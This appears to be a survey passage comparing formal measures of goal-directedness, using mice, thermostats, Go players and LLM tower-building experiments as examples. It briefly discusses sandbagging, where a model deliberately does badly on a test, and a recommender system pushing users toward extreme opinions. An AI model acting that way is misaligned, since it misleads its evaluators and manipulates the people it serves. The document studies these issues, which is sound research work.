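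The comparison also handles some agents that other definitions get wrong. It makes no difference that Shin is waiting behind the Go player, because the comparison doesn't depend on what would happen if the player were absent. Alice, whose button secretly destroys paintings, counts as someone who wants to create them, because Dennett's method assigns her the beliefs that her evidence supports. The policy network counts as an agent although it no longer learns, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition generally excludes policies that have stopped changing.

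The method is more likely to miss optimizers with simple workings. The goal of Flint's square-root program is short: make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. But this goal doesn't predict that the estimate will move from 1 to 1.004. The program's update rule is also short and does predict the move, so the method classifies the program as a device. Filan regards programs of this kind as clear examples of optimization, because he can see from the algorithm that each step improves the result a little.

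## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The comparison between a goal-based and a mechanical description depends heavily on which mechanical descriptions the judge allows. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction, but they leave out the mechanical description and measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures the degree to which a system is goal-directed, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition only classifies systems as agents or non-agents.

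### The most random way to succeed

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The judge describes this with a causal model of three variables. S is the position of the cheese, D is the direction the mouse moves, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D because the mouse can tell where the cheese is, and S and D together determine T. The judge then treats D as a decision and proposes a goal, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

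To test this goal, the judge has to know what a mouse with that goal would do. Assuming perfect play would exclude clumsy mice, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and level of success. If a mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the most random policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. A mouse that always succeeds when the cheese is on the left, and 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, has the same average but a less random policy.

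For a single decision, these policies all have the form

P(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum covers all the options d′. The parameter β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy picks every option with equal probability, and as β grows it picks the best option more reliably. A negative β favours the worst option. For the mouse, β = ln 2 gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8.

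The score uses the policy from this set that best predicts what the system really does:

score = average of ln P(actual decision) − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of options. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up. For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

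### Three propositions and an odd result

MacDermott and colleagues prove three propositions about the score. The first is that the score stays the same if the judge adds a constant to all utilities or multiplies them by any nonzero number. A simpler method, which fixes β at 1 in the formula, doesn't have this property. It gives the perfect mouse an average log probability of −0.13, which rises to −0.018 if the judge doubles all the utilities. The mouse would then seem more goal-directed just because the judge had used a different scale.

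The second proposition gives the score's limits. The score is never below zero, and it is always zero for a system that acts completely at random. A decision with n options adds at most ln n, and a system reaches the maximum if there is only one best policy and the system follows it. Ten decisions like the mouse's could therefore give a total score of at most 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over random behaviour. A longer task gives more opportunity to collect such evidence, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

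According to the third proposition, a system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. All policies then achieve the same utility, so the most random of them just picks actions at random, which doesn't help predict what the system will do. A goal that is indifferent to everything scores zero for the same reason.

Because the first proposition allows the utilities to be multiplied by −1, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and perfect failure is as unlikely as perfect success. They add that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. Anyone who wants to know what a system is trying to do needs this correction, because without it the score can't distinguish a Go player trying to win from one trying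 to lose.

### Keeping actions out of the goal

A judge may have no particular goal in mind, for example when checking whether a recommendation system influences its users' preferences in some unknown way. The judge can then name the target variables, which are the variables the system's goal might depend on, and take the highest score that any utility function of them achieves. If the mouse's only target variable is T, just three goals matter: getting the cheese, not getting it, and indifference.

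If the targets included the system's own actions, any deterministic policy would score the maximum for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting goals depend only on other variables. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, would score 0.69 for the goal of going left. If T is the only target, it scores zero, because it gets the cheese only half the time. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on goals about its own text wouldn't be very informative.

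Excluding actions isn't enough if the targets reveal what the actions were. Suppose the targets are the position of the cheese and the place where the mouse ends up. Together these show which way the mouse went, so a judge can write a goal that rewards it for ending up wherever its policy takes it. Every deterministic mouse then scores 0.69 again. Leaving out the position of the cheese would prevent most of these goals, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that targets sometimes have to include a variable the system doesn't influence, such as the instruction that determines the goal of an instruction-following system. They mention a penalty on complex goals as an alternative, and a judge could use both.

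Leaving out too much causes the opposite error, since a system may get a low score if its goal involves something the judge didn't think of. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, rather than evidence that there is none.

They also prove a result that bears on Filan's liver. If a system affects one set of variables only through another, it scores at least as high for the second set as for the first. For example, a liver that affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health scores at least as high for some goal about health as for any goal about money. By the same reasoning, it scores at least as high for some goal about its chemicals as for any goal about health. The score doesn't determine where to stop, which is the same problem Filan's reader found with mediation.

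MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this result. A system pursuing a goal for next week must already appear goal-directed with respect to whatever it affects tomorrow in order to reach that goal, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait a week for evidence.

### A walk along a cliff

One test of the score used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of +10 for being in the top right corner. The squares between these corners are a cliff, where the reward is −10, and the reward in any other square is −1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it.

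For a known goal, the computer only has to find the best β. It raises β if the agent gets more utility than the current model policy and lowers β if the agent gets less. For an unknown goal, a small neural network represents the utility of each square, and the computer adjusts both β and the network. This search can miss the best goal, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

One experiment used optimal policies but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four.

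| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal drops because more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes doing well weaker evidence of trying. The score for the goal found by the search stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the search finds a narrower goal that rewards only those. In the first row, the search finds a goal that scores lower than the actual one, so it can miss better candidates.

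In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy except that it sometimes moved at random. With random moves 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the actual goal, compared with at least 16.8 for the optimal policies in the table. At 50 per cent it scored 0.20. One likely reason for the large drop is that the formula for P(d | s) assigns very low probability to serious mistakes, whereas this agent is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. With the goal unknown, the scores at those two rates were 26.1 and 2.9. Someone who tests only the right goal could therefore miss an agent that pursues it steadily but makes random mistakes.

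The score also covers only the situations a system actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. Computing the score requires trying out other policies in the system's environment, and may be intractable for larger problems.

### Rocks and thermostats

A rock that can only stay where it is scores zero for every goal, because it has one option and ln 1 = 0. But the score depends on which options the judge lists. If they are "stay" and "roll away", the rock always stays, so it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, for the goal of lying by the path, which is as much as the perfect mouse scores. If the judge lists 100 places where the rock could go, it scores ln 100, or about 4.6. Unlike Kosoy's baseline, which favours simple policies, a uniform guess gives the rock's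 staying still a low probability when there are many options.

A thermostat has two settings, heating and off. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Heating makes a cold room comfortable but a warm one hot. Switching off lets a warm room cool to a comfortable temperature but leaves a cold one cold. A working thermostat always picks the setting that makes the room comfortable, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A short mechanical rule predicts the thermostat just as well, but this doesn't affect the score because the calculation doesn't include such rules.

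If the thermostat gets stuck on "heat", it makes the room comfortable only half the time. No policy aimed at comfort predicts its behaviour better than guessing, so it scores zero for comfort. But if the goal is "the warmer, the better", heating is always the best option, so the stuck thermostat gets the maximum score.

| Device | The room should be comfortable | The warmer, the better |
|---|---|---|
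| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | 0 | 0.69 |

Both goals depend only on the temperature of the room, so keeping actions out of the goal doesn't exclude either of them. If the target variable is "comfortable or not", the stuck thermostat scores zero for every goal. If it is the temperature, the search finds the goal "the warmer, the better", and the stuck thermostat scores as high as the working one. The choice of target variable therefore determines the verdict on the stuck thermostat.

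*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the measure can show that a system's behaviour roughly maximizes some utility function, but not that this function is the system's own. That may be enough for the paper's argument, which treats human override as an obstacle to a wide range of goals, but not for finding out what a particular system's goal is.

Fixing the goal in advance helps only in a balanced environment. If the room is too cold 90 per cent of the time, the stuck thermostat makes it comfortable 90 per cent of the time. Its score for comfort is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.69 = 0.37, almost twice the score of the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five.

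A judge could rule out the stuck thermostat and the rock by counting only options that the system takes in some circumstances. Each would then have one option and score zero for every goal. However, a guard who never leaves a door would also score zero, even if he stays to keep burglars out.

The table assumes that the judge lists options in the way most people would.

| Case and goal | Options | Score |
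|---|---|---|
| Rock: it lies by the path | One | 0 |
| Bottle cap: the water is in the bottle | One | 0 |
| Liver: its owner's bank balance is high | Many | High if most alternatives would make the owner too ill to earn |
| Ball in a valley: the ball is at the bottom | One | 0 |
| Empty board: the board is empty | One | 0 |
| Thermostat: the room is comfortable | Two | 0.69, the maximum |
| Go player: his side wins | All legal moves | Positive, and higher for a better player |

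The Go player with Shin behind him shows the effect of the missing minus sign. Suppose he can either play well, which wins 60 per cent of games, or play so badly that Shin takes over and wins 99 per cent. He always plays well, which is the worse option for his side, so without the minus sign he gets the maximum score both for the goal of winning and for the goal of losing. With the minus sign, his score for winning is −0.69. Alice similarly gets a negative score for wanting paintings, because her button secretly destroys them. In both cases, the causal model contains what the actions really do, not what the person believes they do.

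### Goals that no action can affect

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure with variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit of the cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless properly qualified, counts any agent as directed at anything it cannot influence.

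The third proposition already prevents this, because a mouse that can't affect whether it gets cheese scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equally goal-directed only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of the goal. The objection would work against a measure that compared each system with the best possible one, since doing nothing in this grid would then count as perfect.

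The empty grid is a more serious problem in the other direction. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of it for cheese plainly wants some, but it also scores zero. The feedback definition of 1943 similarly fails to count the cat at the empty mousehole as having a goal.

The cheese-craving stone can't affect its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the third proposition may deal with this case, which they describe as a step towards a harder one.

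In the harder case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Unlike the stone, this mouse has a real choice, and its choice may affect where it is along the way. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one formalizes the example and on what "affecting" a utility function means. The proposition's wording leaves room for doubt, because it requires that the decision have no causal route to the variables the utility depends on. But its proof uses only the fact that all policies achieve the same expected utility. This also holds in the black hole case, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of ending up in the black hole.

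The rest of the objection concerns the choice of target. If the judge also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the left.

### Ever finer goals

The objection that goals can be more or less specific is harder to answer. The mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether being granted the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the mouse. More generally, they ask how one can tell a goal described by a list of conditions apart from a goal with one more condition.

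If cheese is the only food in the grid, the same moves achieve "get cheese" and "get food", so the two goals have the same score. Adding a piece of bread would distinguish these two goals, but it would not distinguish "get cheese" from "get yellow food".

When a broad goal and a narrow one both fit the behaviour, the score also favours the narrow one. Suppose there are four doors with cheese behind two of them, and the mouse always takes the nearer of the two. For the goal of getting cheese, the best prediction gives each door with cheese a probability of 1/2, so the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.69. For the goal of getting the nearest cheese, the prediction is certain, and the score is ln 4, or 1.39. But the mouse may care only about cheese and have no reason to walk further than necessary. The narrow goals in CliffWorld got their high scores in the same way. Taken to its limit, this preference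 leads back to a goal that specifies everything the system brings about, so a judge who searches through many goals must also penalise complexity.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse to the grid. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, one that walks away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, a judge has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A judge can avoid much of this by treating the second mouse's habits as a fixed part of the environment, but a goal that predicts the first mouse's behaviour well against those habits may predict it badly against a different rival.

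### Unwilling or unable

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying, or that it is trying but isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a system's result with the best it could achieve with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with its abilities − random result).

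A value of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the tester has underestimated the system's abilities.

Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while another knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80 per cent of the time. If reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1, both mice average 0.6, and random movement averages 0. The first mouse could not do better than 0.6, so its goal-directedness is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The second could average 1, so its goal-directedness is 0.6/1 = 0.6. Both mice score 0.19 on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues if the causal model contains only the cheese's true position. Adding the smell to the model would raise the first mouse's score to 0.69, but there is no similarly simple fix for a system that has all the information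 and reasons badly.

Everitt and colleagues applied their definition to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a block of 8 centimetres, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 readings would reduce it to 0.2 centimetres.

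The researchers tested each model's abilities by giving it parts of the task separately. For the tower-building task, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the height of the resulting tower. They ran each model 30 times on each task and used 10,000 simulations for each setting. As an invented example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, simulated ones 18 and the model's own 17.4, the model's goal-directedness is (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.8.

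A second task gave the models the heights of the blocks and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required them to build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was too small to be sure it was real. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better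 than the other models when they also had to choose the towers.

Everitt and colleagues checked some other explanations for the shortfall. Models often do worse in long conversations, so the researchers gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it up to its simulated best. The models ranked roughly the same across all four tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

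The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it makes equally little effort on both, it seems less able than it is, and the formula gives it a high value. The method also assumes that the model is pursuing the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that ignored the blocks because it was pursuing another goal would seem unmotivated.

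*GDM paper*, a short online review, reads the results more favourably than Everitt and colleagues do. It puts the best two models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70, which leaves little room to measure progress on these tasks. It suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a sandbagging model might show unexpectedly low goal-directedness. This would work only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and only if the model did well on the parts separately.

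The formula is less useful for the standard cases. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking abilities into account could deal with the stone and the black hole, but a stone can do no better than random behaviour, so the formula divides zero by zero and its result is undefined. It is more useful for an amateur Go player, who can count as fully goal-directed while losing most of his games, provided somebody can measure his abilities separately.

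In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss both measures but score a model by the share of its moves that are optimal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Larger grids and more walls made its moves worse, while rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

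They also reconstructed, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of where it seemed to represent itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on this map. More than half of these errors may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

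## Requiring success when circumstances change

MacDermott and colleagues' score covers only the situations a system actually meets. A definition can also cover how the system would do in other situations. A system's counterfactual breadth is the range of changed circumstances in which it would still reach its goal. A dog that wanted to be by a path would walk back if somebody carried it away, but a rock would not.

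### Two bottle caps

In October 2018 Stuart Armstrong suggested a test of this kind in a comment on Filan's post about bottle caps. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has arms and manufacturing equipment. On an ordinary day it stays on just as a plastic cap does, so comparing each cap with its absence gives both the same score. But the superintelligent cap would also stay on in a great many circumstances where the plastic one would come off, such as when someone tries to unscrew it.

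One reader asked how Armstrong would count and weight the circumstances, since under likely conditions a boulder outperforms a person at many tasks, such as staying on a mountainside for a thousand winters.

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a post by Armstrong that the comment cites, is about how well something inside a thermostat, a careful human or a superintelligent robot tracks the temperature. Armstrong considers wider and wider sets of environments.

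- In a laboratory, all three do well.
- In everyday surroundings, somebody may leave the thermometer in the sun. The human or the robot would move it into the shade, but the thermostat can't.
- If a rather stupid opponent tampers with the measurements, the thermostat is hopeless, while the human and the robot protect theirs.
- If the opponent is very intelligent, the human fails too.
- In the set of all possible environments, even the robot fails somewhere.

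No system has unlimited breadth, then, and a definition that required success everywhere would exclude everything.

Testing a system in a wider range of circumstances can also show what its goal is. If somebody replaces the wire that leads into a thermostat, the thermostat follows the current in the new wire, whatever the temperature is. If engineers train a neural network to tell black cats from white dogs, they can't say whether it has learned to detect cats or blackness until they test it on a white cat. Filan has a similar worry about networks that optimize for something other than their reward. Armstrong cautions that the concept must still have a clear meaning in the new environment. If somebody melts the bottle, there is no longer a fact about whether the cap is staying on it, so the cap hasn't failed.

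### Succeeding without knowing which world it is

Kosoy objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning, which is in effect a demand for a particular kind of breadth. The review of *The ground of optimization* sums up the point as "agency = optimization + learning".

Suppose there is food behind one of two doors. One robot always goes through the left door. Another tries the left door and, if it finds nothing, goes through the right one. When the food is on the left, both robots reach it equally fast. For each position of the food, some simple robot goes straight to it, but Kosoy requires a single robot that finds the food whichever door it is behind.

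Kosoy's warning that pandemics would otherwise count as risks from optimizers also covers vacuum bubbles, which "optimize" for expanding. A vacuum bubble is a hypothetical region of space in a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Nothing we could put in its way would stop it, so it would pass any test based on obstacles. But it expands only because of how our universe happens to work. In a universe where such bubbles shrink, it couldn't find another way to grow.

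Bacteria are harder to exclude. A single bacterium learns very little, but a population can evolve resistance to a drug that its ancestors never encountered. This is a lot like learning, so an epidemic might satisfy Kosoy's requirement if the judge treats the whole population as one system.

### Adding up success over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned breadth into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its score is

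Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, which determines the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's description length, so each extra bit halves its weight.

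There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although there is a polynomial that fits these four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that makes this kind of guess does well on average, but not every time. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty banknotes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note, except on the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says "yes". After twelve wins, "yes" is still the intelligent choice, though someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Averaging over many environments gives most of the weight to simpler games, in which "yes" keeps winning.

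In an invented example, three environments have description lengths of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that collects half the reward in each scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter therefore give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, and follows the table nine times out of ten. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The low score is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence, but if the measure were used as a test for optimizers, it would miss a program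 that plans twenty moves ahead to win at one game.

Legg and Hutter's measure could also miss the superintelligent bottle cap. The environment sets the goal by giving rewards, which the agent has to collect. Legg and Hutter chose this because a built-in goal would limit an agent to that one goal. But a cap whose only goal is to stay on its bottle may ignore the rewards and score close to zero. The network Filan worries about also has a goal of its own. To find such systems, a judge has to keep the goal fixed and vary only the world around them.

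A rock, meanwhile, scores more than zero, because some environments pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

The weights are also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that almost all environments have a description length of more than 100 bits, yet these contribute almost nothing to the score. The paper also raises Kosoy's concern about the programming language. In a language with a 2-bit command for chess, a chess program could earn up to 1/4 from that game alone, so Deep Blue might outscore the generalist.

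### Changing what actions do

The definition by Kenton and colleagues also depends on changed circumstances, but it requires the system to adapt rather than succeed. Their example of a false optimizer is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other shape would reduce the flow more, but the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

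They argue that this improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues in two ways. That method is based only on a system's behavior, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also compares the lengths of descriptions, which doesn't help with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice. Such a system may adapt, but its policy is already as short as it can be.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses a direction, D, but there is ice, so it has only a 75 per cent chance of ending up on the chosen side and otherwise slips to the other side. X is its final position. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right, and U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

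Each of the three variables has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism of X, written M_X, is how slippery the ice is. M_U is how likely the cheese is to be on the right, and M_D is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. The mouse can't know if somebody moves the cheese in a single run, but if somebody changes M_U, the cheese is in a new place in most runs from then on, and the mouse can learn this.

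| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse should aim left to slide right. A mouse that learns about such changes switches its rule whenever either percentage crosses 50%.

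An experimenter who didn't know that there was an agent in this system could find it as follows:

1. Take any two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, such as M_U → M_D, check whether M_D still responds to M_U when U has no effect on anything else. Then check whether M_D stops responding when D has no effect on anything. If the answer to both is yes, mark the arrow as terminal.
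3. Wherever a terminal arrow leads from M_U to M_D, label D a decision and U a utility, which means something the agent wants for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the first step gives this graph, together with an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable:

D → X → U

M_X → M_D ← M_U

The arrow from M_U is terminal because U affects nothing else. If the mouse's position no longer depended on its choice, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the location of the cheese. The arrow from M_X isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. The method therefore identifies the cheese as the mouse's goal in choosing a direction, and its position as only a means.

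The requirement that the response stop when D has no effects excludes the wooden door that sticks in damp climates. If a builder bricks up the doorway so that opening the door has no effects, the door still sticks in damp air. The method also correctly finds no agents in a simple chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, because no mechanism responds to another.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that agents choose the best policy after every change, which few real agents do. Another is that only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows, so they assume that whatever passes the test is an agent. Their proof shows that the method finds ideal agents, but not that the definition is right.

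The paper also gives examples where the method fails because the assumptions don't hold. If a human and a robot assistant share the same goal, the method merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent that succeeds only by influencing another agent's habits. For instance, a traffic warden may fine badly parked drivers because she wants clear streets. A fine doesn't clear the street that day, but it works because drivers expect fines and change how they park. The method holds the drivers' habits fixed while it examines the warden, so it doesn't recognise her fines as decisions.

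The test can also reveal goal-directed influence that the usual diagram of a system doesn't show. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks may push its users towards extreme opinions, because these make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, their clicks would change, which would change the model and then the system's policy. By their test, the system is therefore still influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

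### Systems that have stopped learning

Neither a finished thermostat nor a trained policy adapts, so each passes the test only when considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

However, the bottle cap gets the same two results as the thermostat. It fails on its own because it doesn't adapt, but it passes if we include the creation process, because its designers would have given it a different thread if bottles had different necks. Including the creation process therefore means that everything people make for a purpose counts as an optimizer.

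Including the training process has a worse drawback for Filan, who wanted to know what the network itself has come to pursue. If engineers change the reward, training produces a different policy, so the method labels the reward as the goal and can't show what the network pursues. When applied to the finished network alone, the method doesn't classify it as an agent.

The verdict on finished systems may be too strict. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt if someone suitably informs them of a change, for example in words. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can do something similar. If someone tells it in its instructions that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other button. A Go network that sees only the board can't be told that the player with fewer points now wins, so it keeps collecting points.

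Arguably, the language model's policy hasn't changed, because it always included what to do if the buttons are swapped. The same is true of a human if the policy covers everything the person might hear, so the judge has to decide what counts as a change of policy and what counts as just another observation. If news can count as a change of policy, the definition is less likely to miss real optimizers, and Filan can test a finished network, provided there is a way to inform it.

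The choice of variables can also change the labels. In an example by Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. These labels are all reasonable, but labelling the thermometer a decision does not mean that it decides anything.

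### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

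Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. He considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divides this time into seven one-minute intervals. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because the radiation reaching it from its surroundings keeps changing. We can define A as "in one of the states the rock passes through in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7" and B as "in one of the states from minutes 2, 4 and 6". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. With other definitions, the same seven minutes would fit any other automaton of this kind. The judge has written the description to fit the event, just as one can write a utility function to fit whatever a rock does in a week.

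Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither A nor B. If the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must be such that it would go to D if it were ever in C. Putnam's construction doesn't ensure this.

But Chalmers then finds that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet this stricter demand. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it in. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in either of them, and between C and D if it starts in either of those. We call the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D and so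 on when it is at 2. If somebody had set the dial to 2, the rock would have gone from C to D, so every counterfactual holds even though the rock does nothing interesting.

Requiring the automaton to respond to inputs excludes this rock, because its clock runs the same way whatever the input. But a device that records every input can still meet this requirement. Chalmers shows that a machine that always prints 0, if given such a record and a dial, implements an automaton that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way. He therefore also requires the state to consist of parts in separate places that can vary independently. For a device to fake a three-part automaton, each of its parts would have to record the previous state of all three, so the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, too long for any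 practically possible object to hold.

Tailoring the goal to the object's behaviour also defeats a requirement of counterfactual breadth. The rock by the path achieves the goal "lie still unless kicked, and then roll two metres" wherever anyone carries it and however hard they try to stop it. The breadth requirement therefore needs a separate limit on goals, such as a preference for short ones. Kenton and colleagues' test avoids this particular problem because it requires the rock's rule to change, and no choice of goal changes that rule.

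Some philosophers deny that such possibilities should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop defends a weaker version of Putnam's result against Chalmers. Chalmers reports that Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a system could really change what the system experiences.

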